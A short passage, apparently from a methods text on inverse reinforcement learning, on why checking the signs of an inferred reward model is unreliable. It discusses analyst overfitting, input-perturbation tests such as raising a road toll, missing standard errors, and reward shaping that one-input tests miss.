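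Inspection also becomes less useful if the analyst keeps changing the model until all the signs look right. The signs are then part of what the analyst fitted, like a held-out sample the analyst has already seen.

Large neural networks have too many parameters to inspect individually. The biggest Google Maps reward has 360 million. The analyst can instead change an input and see how the reward responds, for instance by raising the toll on a road and checking that the road's reward falls. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and those that matter in a new setting may be missing from the data. The reward in the fiction study takes the text of each chapter as input, so there is no complete list of cases to check. The econirl version also provides no standard errors, which makes it harder to tell whether an unexpected sign is more than noise.

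Testing one input at a time can also fail to detect shaping. If the potential depends on a driver's location but not on the toll, raising the toll lowers the shaped reward and the true reward by the same amount. The inferred reward would then pass the toll test even if its value for every road were wrong.
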